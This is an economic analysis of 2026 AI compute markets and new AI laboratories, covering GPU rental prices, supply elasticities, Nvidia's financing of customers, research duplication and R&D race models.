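When Denain and Wu priced training runs from around 2025, they assumed that an H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Another measure showed that H100 rents had risen by about 35 percent since January. If both measures track the same market, rents were near $2 an hour at the start of the year. Rents for some newer chips more than doubled.

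| Chip | Rise in rent during 2026 | Nebius's hourly price before October | Price from 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | 160% | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | 120% | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | $7.85 | $9.50 |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports the increases during 2026, using data published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the cloud company Nebius's on-demand prices. Those prices are well above the $2.74 index, so a newcomer that can't commit to a long contract probably pays much more per chip than a large laboratory does.

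Chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but in 2026 even the six-year-old A100 came to cost more to rent than it had in January. Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines Lab's first round and has an interest in showing strong demand for AI, but Nebius also raised its prices, and it has to find customers who will pay them. Prices may have started to fall since then. The Information reported in early December that rental rates were falling.

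### How much of a purchase is new capacity

Suppose buyers already use Q chips and a newcomer wants D more, whatever the price. The split between new chips and chips taken from others depends on two numbers. The price elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which suppliers expand when the price rises by 1 percent. The price elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which other buyers cut back. For a newcomer that is small compared with the market, the calculation is:

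1. The newcomer's order raises the price by some fraction p.
2. Suppliers respond by adding s × p × Q chips, and other buyers give up d × p × Q.
3. Together these must cover the order, so (s + d) × p × Q = D, and p = D ÷ (Q × (s + d)).
4. Putting p back into step 2 gives the result:

new capacity = D × s ÷ (s + d)

The rest of the order, a share of d ÷ (s + d), comes from other buyers. (In the first section, the letter d stood for this share.)

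If the supply elasticity (s) is 0.2 and the demand elasticity (d) is 0.8, 20 percent of the chips the newcomer rents are new capacity. If it rents 10,000 chips, suppliers make 2,000 more and other buyers give up 8,000. If s is 2 and d is still 0.8, about 71 percent are new, so suppliers make about 7,100 more and other buyers give up about 2,900. These elasticities are assumptions, but the evidence from suppliers shows roughly when each case applies.

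The first case applies over about a year, which is long enough for TSMC to refit old lines but not to build a fab. SK hynix's results allow a rough check. In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped about 10 percent more DRAM than in the second, at prices almost 30 percent higher. If rising demand caused the whole change, s was a little under 0.4. Some of the extra output must have come from much earlier investments, so the response to price alone was probably smaller.

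One slow stage can also hold back the whole chain, since every finished chip needs its share of each part. If part i accounts for a share kᵢ of the cost and has a supply elasticity of sᵢ, then:

1 ÷ s = the sum of kᵢ ÷ sᵢ over all parts

Suppose memory makes up 30 percent of the cost and has an elasticity of 0.1, while everything else has an elasticity of 1. Dividing each cost share by its elasticity and adding the results gives 0.3 ÷ 0.1 + 0.7 ÷ 1 = 3.7, so s, the reciprocal, is only 0.27 for the finished chip. Doubling the number of fabs would help little until the memory plants expanded too.

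The second case applies over about five years, long enough for TSMC to open fabs that it has not yet started. High profits should also lead memory makers to produce more. Stephen Innes, an investment manager quoted by Asianet Newsable, expects Samsung and Micron to expand until SK hynix loses some of its pricing power. But 71 percent may be too high, because SK hynix expects to be short of memory for most of those five years and other buyers have more time to adjust, for example by designing models that need less computing. If d and s both rise to 2, only half of the newcomer's purchases add new capacity.

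Some of the wafers and memory for a newcomer's chips would otherwise go into consumer electronics, so AI computing grows by more than the formula gives for the market as a whole. Ganglani reports that the memory shortage is making it harder for makers of phones, computers and game consoles to avoid raising prices. At TSMC, smartphone revenue fell 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 20 percent. An owner of idle chips can also supply a tenant without waiting for a new fab, as SpaceX's leases show.

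The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that price determines who gets the chips. In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had more demand than it could meet, yet it honoured the prices on existing orders while its costs rose, so it expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent. A seller that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose which of them to supply. If its output is fixed for the year, every chip it sells to a newcomer leaves one fewer for other buyers.

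### How large the newcomers' demand is

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) estimates nearly $800 billion for the top five cloud companies, rising to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

By Radical Ventures' count, neolabs raised about $26 billion in the two quarters before its June 2026 report. At that pace they would raise $52 billion in a year. If they spent 60 percent of that on compute, it would come to about $31 billion, or 4 percent of what the four companies planned to spend. In the first case above, adding 4 percent to demand would raise the price by about 4 percent, so neolabs can't have caused much of a 160 percent rise in H200 rents.

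xAI is much larger. SpaceX's AI segment spent $40 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, as much as Radical Ventures' 40 neolabs had raised since 2024. It bought chips ahead of other buyers but then rented many of them to Anthropic and Google, so the established laboratories got back part of what it had taken.

FutureSearch has forecast how much computing capacity six other newcomers will have at the end of 2028:

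| Company | Median forecast | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0.9 GW | 0.15 to 1.8 GW |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | 0.06 to 1.09 GW |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | 0.01 to 1.15 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | 0.025 to 0.75 GW |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | 0.01 to 0.6 GW |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | 0.003 to 0.21 GW |

The medians add up to about 1.7 gigawatts. That is a sixth of the ten gigawatts OpenAI is planning through Stargate, its data-centre programme, and only a third more than xAI's Memphis campus had in September 2026. The total is uncertain and probably a little low, because most of the ranges extend much further above the median than below it. But more than half of it depends on Thinking Machines Lab, whose agreement with Nvidia is for at least a gigawatt. FutureSearch (2026) lowered its forecast for the company slightly because it doubts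 that the company can finance so much. Its low figure for Reflection allows for about a 25 percent chance that a larger company will absorb the team. AMI Labs had not disclosed a compute contract of a stated size by mid-October.

The end of 2028 falls between the one-year and five-year cases. With s = 1 and d = 0.8, about 0.95 of the 1.7 gigawatts would be new capacity, and other buyers would give up the remaining 0.75. Spread across the market, that loss would barely slow a company planning ten gigawatts. A university or small start-up that rents by the hour would notice it more, because it has no long contract to protect it from higher prices.

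### Why Nvidia invests in its customers

Radical Ventures ranks Nvidia as the most active strategic investor in model developers, ahead of any venture firm. By August 2026 Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier AI laboratories, including large laboratories as well as newcomers, according to Fortune (2026).

One reason is that Nvidia's largest customers are also becoming its competitors. Google rents out its own TPUs, and other cloud companies also design chips. In November an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share against these chips, and Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, largely avoided the question, Tom's Hardware reports. A wider range of customers makes Nvidia less dependent on a few cloud companies. Sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies nearly tripled in a year, from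 about $16 billion to $47.5 billion a quarter, and their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from 31 to 44 percent. But this group includes manufacturers and smaller cloud companies, and a small cloud company may rent its chips to a large laboratory.

Supplier financing can move chips from large buyers to small ones because a newcomer without revenue can't easily sign a long lease or borrow. SK hynix, for example, says it checks customers' financial health and ability to raise funds before it builds capacity for them, so an ambitious start-up with little cash may have no effect on supply. Nvidia's money lets such a start-up pay, and Nvidia can also give it an early place in the queue, as it did for Safe Superintelligence.

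Investing in a start-up that buys its chips can be cheap for Nvidia. With a gross margin of about 75 percent, a chip that sells for $1 costs Nvidia about 25 cents to make. If Nvidia invests $1 and the start-up spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets its dollar back and has shares that cost it about 25 cents. But the shares are this cheap only when Nvidia has chips to spare. During a shortage, it could have sold the same chip to someone else for $1, so the shares effectively cost it the full dollar. Nvidia is therefore most tempted to create sales this way when demand is weak.

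Much of Nvidia's financial support goes to large laboratories. Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees, $105 billion of which supports a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI. Because Nvidia backs OpenAI as well as newcomers, its support does little to shift chips towards small buyers overall.

Nvidia also finances its own suppliers, which is more likely to add capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes agreements with two chip-packaging companies, worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and billions more for expansion at SPIL. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, is to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5 times. In the formula, Nvidia raises D when it funds a newcomer and s when it funds a packaging plant.

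### Does supplier financing inflate demand?

Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 13 percent in a quarter, and its sales to everyone else grew by 25 percent. After the company's August results, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) argued that Nvidia was funding the buyers behind the faster growth, through $101 billion of equity in start-ups and cloud companies and by giving customers longer to pay. Its average wait for payment had risen from 45 to 60 days. The analyst Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, said Nvidia was shifting from a technology company to a finance company, with more exposure to its customers' failures.

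Kress had already defended the investments when Nvidia presented those results, saying she expected excellent returns and that "our risk is limited". She called Nvidia's hardware "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer can use it if a partner changes its plans. On its earnings call, Nvidia also described its growth forecast as "a supply-constrained outlook", according to StatementDog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. If Nvidia can't make enough chips for its existing customers, it has little reason to pay for more customers.

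The next quarter's results also weakened Tunguz's case. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 23 percent and its sales to other buyers grew by 18 percent, so sales to the buyers it helps to fund were no longer growing faster.

Nvidia is paying for a noticeable part of AI laboratories' demand for its chips, but probably not most of it. Kress expects the laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, or roughly $185 billion on Nvidia's latest forecasts. Nvidia's $50 billion of investments in laboratories would cover 27 percent of that if they spent it all on its chips in one year. Tunguz's figure of $101 billion would cover more than half, but it includes cloud companies, and the money will last longer than a year.

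Rising rents for old chips support Nvidia's position, since rents would not rise if many of those chips stood idle. But laboratories that depend on investors' money pay some of those rents, and SpaceX raised $40 billion of debt in 2026 to buy chips and expand its data centres. If investors and lenders lost confidence at the same time, demand for chips could fall much faster than the number of people using AI.

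### Who loses when a newcomer fails

If a newcomer fails, its shareholders lose money first. They include Nvidia, which may lose both its stake and a customer. Who loses money next depends on how the newcomer got its chips.

If a newcomer that fails had rented its chips, the owner gets them back and has to find another tenant. Suppose Reflection gave up its lease after a year and SpaceX could rent the chips out again only at half the price. SpaceX would receive $75 million a month less than it had planned, or $2.25 billion over the remaining 30 months. If rents had risen instead, SpaceX would gain from Reflection's failure.

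The chips' owner may also have borrowed against them. In July 2026, Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed chips and its customers' promised payments. If those customers fail, the lenders' main protection is the resale or rental value of the chips. Nvidia has also taken on some of this risk. It backs $3.5 billion of lease obligations for cloud partners, and it has $32 billion of agreements in which it sells the hardware and takes a share of the rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. If Nvidia guarantees that minimum, it will have to make up the difference when rental revenue falls below it.

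Kress's argument that chips are fungible holds best when one company fails while others are still short of compute. It is much weaker if many fail at once, because the owners would all be looking for tenants at the same time. Newcomers depend on the same investors and the same expectations about AI, so they are likely to fail around the same time. The losses would then also reach suppliers. According to Ganglani, the Bank of Korea has estimated that South Korea's exports could fall by as much as $100 billion if large American technology companies cut their spending on infrastructure.

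If a newcomer stopped training large models, its chips would probably go to the established laboratories or the cloud companies that serve them, which have the most customers and money. Microsoft got access to some of Inflection's clusters in this way. Any capacity that suppliers had built because of the newcomer's orders would still exist, and rivals could rent it for less than the newcomer had paid.

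## Whether newcomers widen the search for methods or duplicate it

A newcomer that takes chips or researchers from a rival can still speed up the field if it uses them to find a method the rival would have missed. If it only repeats the rival's experiments, the field uses twice the chips and researchers' time to get the same result. Economists have modeled this trade-off, mostly for patent races.

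### Ten attempts and ten copies

Suppose each new training method has a 5 percent chance of working. If ten teams each try a different method, and their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. If all ten teams try the same method in the same way, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 5 percent.

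Real projects fall somewhere in between, because methods that look different can rest on the same assumption. Suppose ten methods share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each method has a 50 percent chance of working if it is. Each method still has a 5 percent chance on its own, but the chance of at least one success is now only about 10 percent, since all ten fail if the assumption is false. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs all assume that training mostly on human text will not be enough. If they are wrong, all three may lose their advantage at once.

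A large laboratory could also try ten methods itself. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on development compute other than final training runs, which is more than most newcomers have raised in total. Anyone arguing that newcomers widen the search therefore has to explain why large laboratories would leave good ideas untried.

Investors told CNBC that researchers are leaving large laboratories because the race for customers allows less room for new model designs and for research on how models work internally, according to in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026). One investor, Elise Stern of the venture firm Eurazeo, says that founders from those laboratories know what works at scale and what their old employers have neglected. Eurazeo has invested in AMI Labs, so she has an interest in that view. Jeff Dean's team gave a similar reason for leaving Google to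 start Discovery Loop, telling Wired that fundamental change in a big company always means overcoming a lot of inertia, as 凤凰网科技's *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (2026) reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already pursuing Discovery Loop's goal of automating AI research. Researchers may leave because they want more control or a larger share of the profits, even when a large laboratory would pay for the same work.

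### What a leader loses when a newcomer takes a tenth

Growth economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates what researchers produce to what they use. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use a version that can be written like this:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is spending on research, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, doubling spending produces less than twice as many ideas. Jones and Williams call this effect "stepping on toes". It occurs because researchers duplicate one another's work, by accident or in a race for the same prize. Charles Jones had earlier argued, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), that data from industrialised countries contradicted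 models in which growth speeds up as research expands.

Jones and Williams apply λ to all the research in an economy. Applying it to each laboratory separately is a rough extension, but it allows a simple calculation. Let the leader's inputs and output both be 1, let λ be 0.5, and move a tenth of the inputs to a newcomer:

1. The leader keeps 0.9 of its inputs and produces 0.9^0.5 = 0.949, so it slows down by about 5 percent.
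2. The newcomer produces 0.1^0.5 = 0.316.
3. If everything the newcomer finds is new, and everyone can use it, total output rises to about 1.26.
4. If the newcomer only repeats the leader's work, total output falls to 0.95.

The gain in the good case is five times the loss in the bad one, but only because λ is so low:

| λ | Leader's output | Total if the newcomer's work is all new and shared | Share of the newcomer's work that must be new to break even |
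|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% |

These values of λ are assumptions, not measurements of AI laboratories. One reason to expect a fairly high value inside one company is that colleagues can see one another's results, so a well-run laboratory avoids much of the accidental repetition that separate companies can't. Its returns still diminish if it funds its best ideas first or grows too large to manage. A newcomer has to be more original to justify the resources it takes when a large laboratory coordinates its own staff well.

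Some of the newcomer's inputs are also new rather than taken from the leader. On the assumptions in the previous section, a little over half of the computing capacity that six newcomers may have by the end of 2028 would be new. If half of the newcomer's inputs are new, the share of original work it needs to break even falls from 16 to 8 percent when λ is 0.5, and from 72 to 36 percent when λ is 0.9.

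### Experiments that need a minimum size

The formula fails for very small laboratories because some experiments are worthless below a certain size. With λ at 0.5, it implies that splitting one laboratory into a hundred equal parts would raise total output tenfold, which is absurd. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of a frontier-sized training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and forecast that it would soon approach $1 billion. If a run costs $500 million, ten companies with $400 million each can't complete any, while one company with the same $4 billion can complete eight.

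Researchers can still find a promising method with small experiments, as the transformer's inventors did. But a small laboratory needs more money, or a larger partner, to test whether the method helps in a large model.

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue that because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, it is generally worth running several, even if some work is duplicated. The main exception they allow is also the need for size, since one large project is better only if the advantages of size outweigh those of variety. In AI, variety probably matters more for finding a method and size for testing it.

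### Why competitors choose similar methods

Dasgupta and Maskin mainly ask whether competing laboratories will choose a good mix of projects. Society benefits from the best result, whoever achieves it, and gains nothing when a second team makes the same discovery. But each laboratory wants to be the one that succeeds, because most of the reward goes to the winner.

Suppose success is worth $1 billion. A familiar method has a 30 percent chance of working, and two laboratories that both use it succeed or fail together and share the prize. One of them could switch to an unusual method with an independent 15 percent chance of working.

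| | Both use the familiar method | One laboratory switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 30% | 40.5% |
| Expected prize of the laboratory that switches | $150 million | $127.5 million |
| Expected prize of its rival | $150 million | $277.5 million |

Switching makes success a third more likely, but the laboratory that switches loses $22.5 million. The benefit goes to its rival, which now has a good chance of being the only winner. So neither laboratory switches. Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that rewards of this kind lead competitors to choose projects that are too similar.

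The result depends on the unusual method being worse or more expensive for the laboratory that tries it. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), Bhattacharya and Mookherjee show that neither companies nor society prefers similar projects for their own sake. If the unusual method in the example also had a 30 percent chance of success, switching to it would raise the laboratory's expected prize to $255 million, so the laboratory would prefer to switch.

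Training a large model in an unusual way is expensive. Anyone can copy DeepSeek's published design or start from Nvidia's open-source training software, and most experienced researchers learned the standard methods at their last job. All of this makes the standard methods cheaper to use but doesn't help a laboratory that wants to try something else. Open publication therefore spreads good methods but, as a side effect, encourages newcomers to use the same ones.

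Suppose instead that a newcomer has few chips, and its rival is so far ahead that the rival takes the whole prize whenever both succeed. Copying the familiar method then earns the newcomer nothing, while the unusual method earns it $105 million on average. That may help explain why SSI, with a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, looked for a new method, while xAI, with one of the world's largest clusters, trained Grok in much the usual way. Companies such as Zhipu and Reflection can follow the leaders and still find buyers, because some customers want a cheaper or open-weight model even if it isn't the best.

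Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, is more favourable to competition. In his model, fiercer competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If splitting a company has the opposite effect to a merger, a team that leaves Google to start its own laboratory should add some new methods and some repeated work. The theory does not determine which effect would be larger in AI.

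Competitors may also take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin find that they do whenever very good results are likely enough, because a company paid only for the best result gains more from a lucky outcome than it loses from a bad one. Investors encourage the same behaviour when they expect one laboratory to be worth $1 trillion and the rest to fail. The newcomers' methods can then be very risky and still too similar.

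### Crowding into the most valuable problems

Laboratories also choose which problems to work on. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among problems of different value. Assuming a fixed number suits AI in the short run, when experienced researchers are scarce.

Their simplest example has two problems and two researchers. Suppose solving one problem is worth $3 billion and solving the other $2 billion, and each laboratory has an independent 40 percent chance of solving whichever it chooses. If they split up, they produce 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = $2 billion on average. If both choose the first problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 64 percent, and they produce 0.64 × 3 = $1.92 billion on average. Society does better if they split up, but each laboratory expects $960 million, half of the $1.92 billion,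 from joining its rival on the first problem and only $800 million from working alone on the second, so both choose the first.

The loss here is only 4 percent. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that when there are many problems of very unequal value, the best division of researchers could produce up to about 20 percent more than the market's. They expect far larger losses when researchers can move on after each discovery, because crowding uses up the best problems early and each success forces the losing teams to start again elsewhere. Patents don't help, because they reward whoever solves a problem without limiting how many people work on it.

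In the example, crowding raised the chance of solving the first problem from 40 to 64 percent. It can also shorten the wait for a solution. If one team would take 20 months on average to solve a problem, and its chance of success is the same every month, two independent teams would take an average of 10 months to produce the first solution. Newcomers that pursue the same goals as the leaders can therefore bring a popular capability forward, as long as they don't copy one another's methods exactly, but less popular work falls behind.

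Automated AI research looks like a popular problem. It has attracted Discovery Loop, Mirendil, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inherent and Recursive Superintelligence, whose founder, Tim Rocktäschel, was reportedly seeking up to $1 billion in spring 2026. Coding attracts many companies because a computer can quickly check whether a program works. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) warns that companies race towards easy discoveries even when harder ones would be more valuable.

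Even so, Jones and Williams fitted their model to economic data and found that a market economy typically does too little research overall, mainly because inventors keep only part of the benefit they create. But their model leaves out harmful inventions, so it can't be used to judge whether faster AI development would be good.

### What the newcomers are trying

Radical Ventures sorts newcomers that aim at general intelligence by the method each is betting on:

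| Bet | What would change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World models | The model predicts the next state of an environment instead of the next word. | World Labs, AMI Labs, Decart |
| Self-improvement | Models propose and test changes to their own design. | Recursive, Inherent |
| Reinforcement learning | Agents learn from trial and error in simulators. | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
| Continual learning | The model keeps learning after its release. | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
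| Diffusion | The model writes a whole block of text and refines it, instead of adding one token at a time. | Inception Labs |
| Energy-based models | The model scores complete answers and searches for the best one. | Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes |

That is a wide range, but the labels exaggerate how much the companies differ. Reflection appears under reinforcement learning alongside Ineffable, yet it first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, as any developer of language models would. Zhipu and Thinking Machines Lab also use a lot of reinforcement learning after this kind of training. Radical Ventures also invests in several of the companies in the table, and a company with its own method is easier to pitch to other investors than one that uses a known one.

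The range of methods also looks narrower when measured in money, because most of the money has gone into an approach the leaders were already taking. Of the newcomers covered in detail so far, xAI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection all train large models by broadly standard methods. SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of about $53 billion in 21 months, more than five times the roughly $10 billion that SSI, Ineffable and AMI Labs have raised in total. xAI rents many of the chips bought with that money to Anthropic and Google, but those companies also develop language models.

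It is harder to establish how many of Radical Ventures' 40 or more neolabs use standard methods, because a slogan about world models or self-improvement doesn't show how a company trains its models. A proper count would require knowing each company's training data, model design and main training objective.

Some newcomers avoid duplication by building on other companies' models. Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded in 2026, raised $110 million to improve how companies use AI. *Stanford professors' AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that Noeri's system adjusts the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step of a task, and changes the models themselves only where that is worthwhile. The system works with closed and open-weight models. Noeri can explore how to combine models without paying for another large training run, though it probably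 won't discover a new way to train a model from scratch.

### Where the researchers come from and where they go

By Radical Ventures' count, DeepMind has produced more than 40 neolab founders, more than the other three frontier laboratories combined. These founders know which experiments DeepMind tried, including failed ones it never published, which should save their companies from repeating some of that work. A shared background can also leave them with the same blind spots, although DeepMind's former staff have pursued quite different approaches, from Silver's superlearners to Reflection's language models. Other founding teams come from universities such as Stanford, Cambridge and MIT and have not worked in industry.

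In China, Lin Junyang led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, which developers have downloaded more than a billion times. He resigned in March 2026, and two months later he was starting a company to build world models and software for robots, 凤凰网科技 reports. Investors put in several hundred million dollars at a valuation of $2 billion before the company had announced a name. After years of work on standard language models, Lin moved to a less crowded method.

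Other moves in 2026 brought researchers back together. Noam Shazeer, who had returned to Google through the Character.AI deal less than two years earlier, announced in June that he was joining OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in the same week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's training team a month earlier. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) concluded that leading researchers were gathering at OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google as the main source. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also found that Google had lost the most.

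Newcomers lose people too. Three of the five co-founders of H Company, a French start-up that raised $220 million in 2024, soon left over what they called operational differences, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. DeepSeek has also lost researchers since mid-2025. Its technical report on DeepSeek V4 lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left. Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance each hired a leading contributor to one of DeepSeek's earlier models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called failing to keep the team together the company's greatest risk, ahead of money or chips.

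### What a researcher costs

Experienced researchers are scarce, so a newcomer that hires one almost always takes them from another employer, and the competition shows up mostly in pay. TechSpot reports that the Financial Times in 2025 put senior AI researchers' pay at $3 million to $7 million a year, with some engineers earning more than $10 million. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* describes Google DeepMind offers of $20 million a year.

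The largest reported offers came from Meta, which was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts them at up to $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesman said such reports were false and that the press had misrepresented the company's pay. Still, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI began raising its own pay after losing staff to Meta. The bidding was mostly between large companies. Newcomers add to the pressure on pay by offering shares that could become very valuable, but they did not start the 2025 bidding and probably did not drive most of it.

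Paying researchers a lot is rational when chips are scarce and expensive, because researchers decide how to use them. At the price Google pays SpaceX, one chip costs about $100,000 a year, so a researcher who earns $5 million a year costs as much as 50 chips. If SSI uses Nvidia's reported investment to rent 25,000 chips, it will have about 500 for each of its 50 employees, at a cost of $50 million a year per employee. A researcher who makes those 500 chips 10 percent more productive is worth $5 million a year.

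Universities can't match the pay that AI companies offer researchers. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven teams instead of competing for a few star researchers. If high pay draws researchers from universities to companies that keep their results secret, it could narrow the search for methods even as the number of companies grows.

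### How a method reaches other laboratories

In the calculation above, total output rose to 1.26 only if the newcomer's work was both new and shared. So far, the newcomers that share the most tend to have the least unusual methods. Zhipu, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection publish model weights and many design details, which helps them attract customers. SSI had released no notable model or research paper by July 2026. A company whose only asset is an unfinished method has good reason to keep it secret, because a rival with more chips could use it first.

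DeepSeek provides the best-documented case of a newcomer's method spreading. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection both based their models' expert layers largely on its published design. Reflection has also described how it tested changes to its training recipe and how often its main training run stopped. Other laboratories can use these reports to avoid some of the same mistakes, so even a model that trails the leaders is useful to research.

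Methods can also spread without a published paper, when researchers change employers or when investors gain access to a startup's work. Shazeer has taken what he knows from Google to Character.AI, back to Google and then to OpenAI. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will work with it on a research framework for machine-learning systems, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). The researchers who left Google may still improve its tools.

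Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to let others reproduce it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from learning that it was possible. If SSI showed that its system learns an unfamiliar task from very little practice, its rivals would know what to look for even if SSI never explained the method.

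Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has adopted a particular newcomer's method, because they can't see most of what goes into training those companies' models. Character.AI published techniques for serving chatbots cheaply, and two months later Google licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Those techniques are a strong candidate for adoption, but it isn't publicly known whether Gemini uses them.

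Poolside is a less clear case. Its idea of rewarding models for code that runs correctly became standard practice, but teams working on the same problem often reach the same solution independently. To show that the larger laboratories learned it from Poolside, someone would need those laboratories' internal records of when they first tried it.

Failures are even harder to trace. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians mostly record successful discoveries, so the known cases of several teams finding the same thing understate how much work is duplicated. Several AI laboratories could each spend $50 million on the same idea, find that it doesn't work and never report it. A newcomer that published its failed experiments would save its rivals that money, but it would get nothing in return unless they did the same.

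## How established laboratories respond, and the pace at the frontier

A newcomer can speed up AI development without passing on any methods, if its arrival makes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google work harder. Economists study this effect with race models, in which several firms compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. The models give different predictions of how firms react to an extra competitor, mostly because they use different assumptions about costs and how far apart the firms are.

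### When a fourth firm joins the race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumes that identical firms each pay for their research once, at the start. Spending more raises a firm's success rate, which is its chance of finishing in any given period. Its expected profit is roughly:

expected profit = V × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

*V* is the prize, *h* the firm's success rate, *a* the combined success rate of its rivals, *r* the interest rate and *x* the firm's spending. An extra rival raises the combined rate *a*, which makes each existing firm less likely to win, so each spends less.

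Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, change one assumption. Their firms keep paying until one of them wins, and then all of them stop. Leaving out a fixed cost of entry, this gives:

expected profit = (V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r)

An extra rival now also shortens the time a firm expects to keep paying. This makes a faster rate of spending more attractive, so each firm spends more.

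Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion, the interest rate is 10 percent, and spending $1 billion gives a firm about a 20 percent chance of success within a year. Quadrupling the spending doubles the success rate.

| | Spending per firm, three firms | Spending per firm, four firms | Average wait, three firms | Average wait, four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start (Loury) | $1.03 billion | $0.87 billion | 17.6 months | 14.4 months |
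| Paid until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) | $0.87 billion a year | $0.95 billion a year | 19.2 months | 13.7 months |

The discovery comes sooner in both cases. In Loury's, four smaller efforts still add up to more than three larger ones.

AI companies have both upfront and ongoing costs. A data centre that xAI has already built resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, while wages and chips on a short lease are closer to the ongoing spending in Lee and Wilde's. But no single invention ends the competition in AI, and companies keep spending after a rival releases a better model. These economic models also assume that firms succeed independently and that a fourth firm doesn't make research more expensive for the other three. In 2026 a new firm probably did raise the others' costs, because memory and chips were scarce.

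Even small additions to these models can change the result. Delbono and Lambertini combined a research race with ordinary competition between the firms' products. In their simulations, total research spending could rise, fall, or rise and then fall as the number of firms grew.

### Rivals that are level and rivals that are far behind

The firms in those races start out equal, but most newcomers start behind. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) allows for a gap. Each industry in its model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Level firms share the market, and fiercer competition cuts their profits, so they have more to gain from getting ahead. A firm that is behind can at best draw level, and fiercer competition makes that less profitable.

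If the follower can't copy the leader, going from full collusion to full price competition raises research effort by 41 percent for each firm that is level with its rival and lowers it by 20 percent for the follower. The total effect depends on how many industries have level rivals. In data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994, Aghion and colleagues found that patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further.

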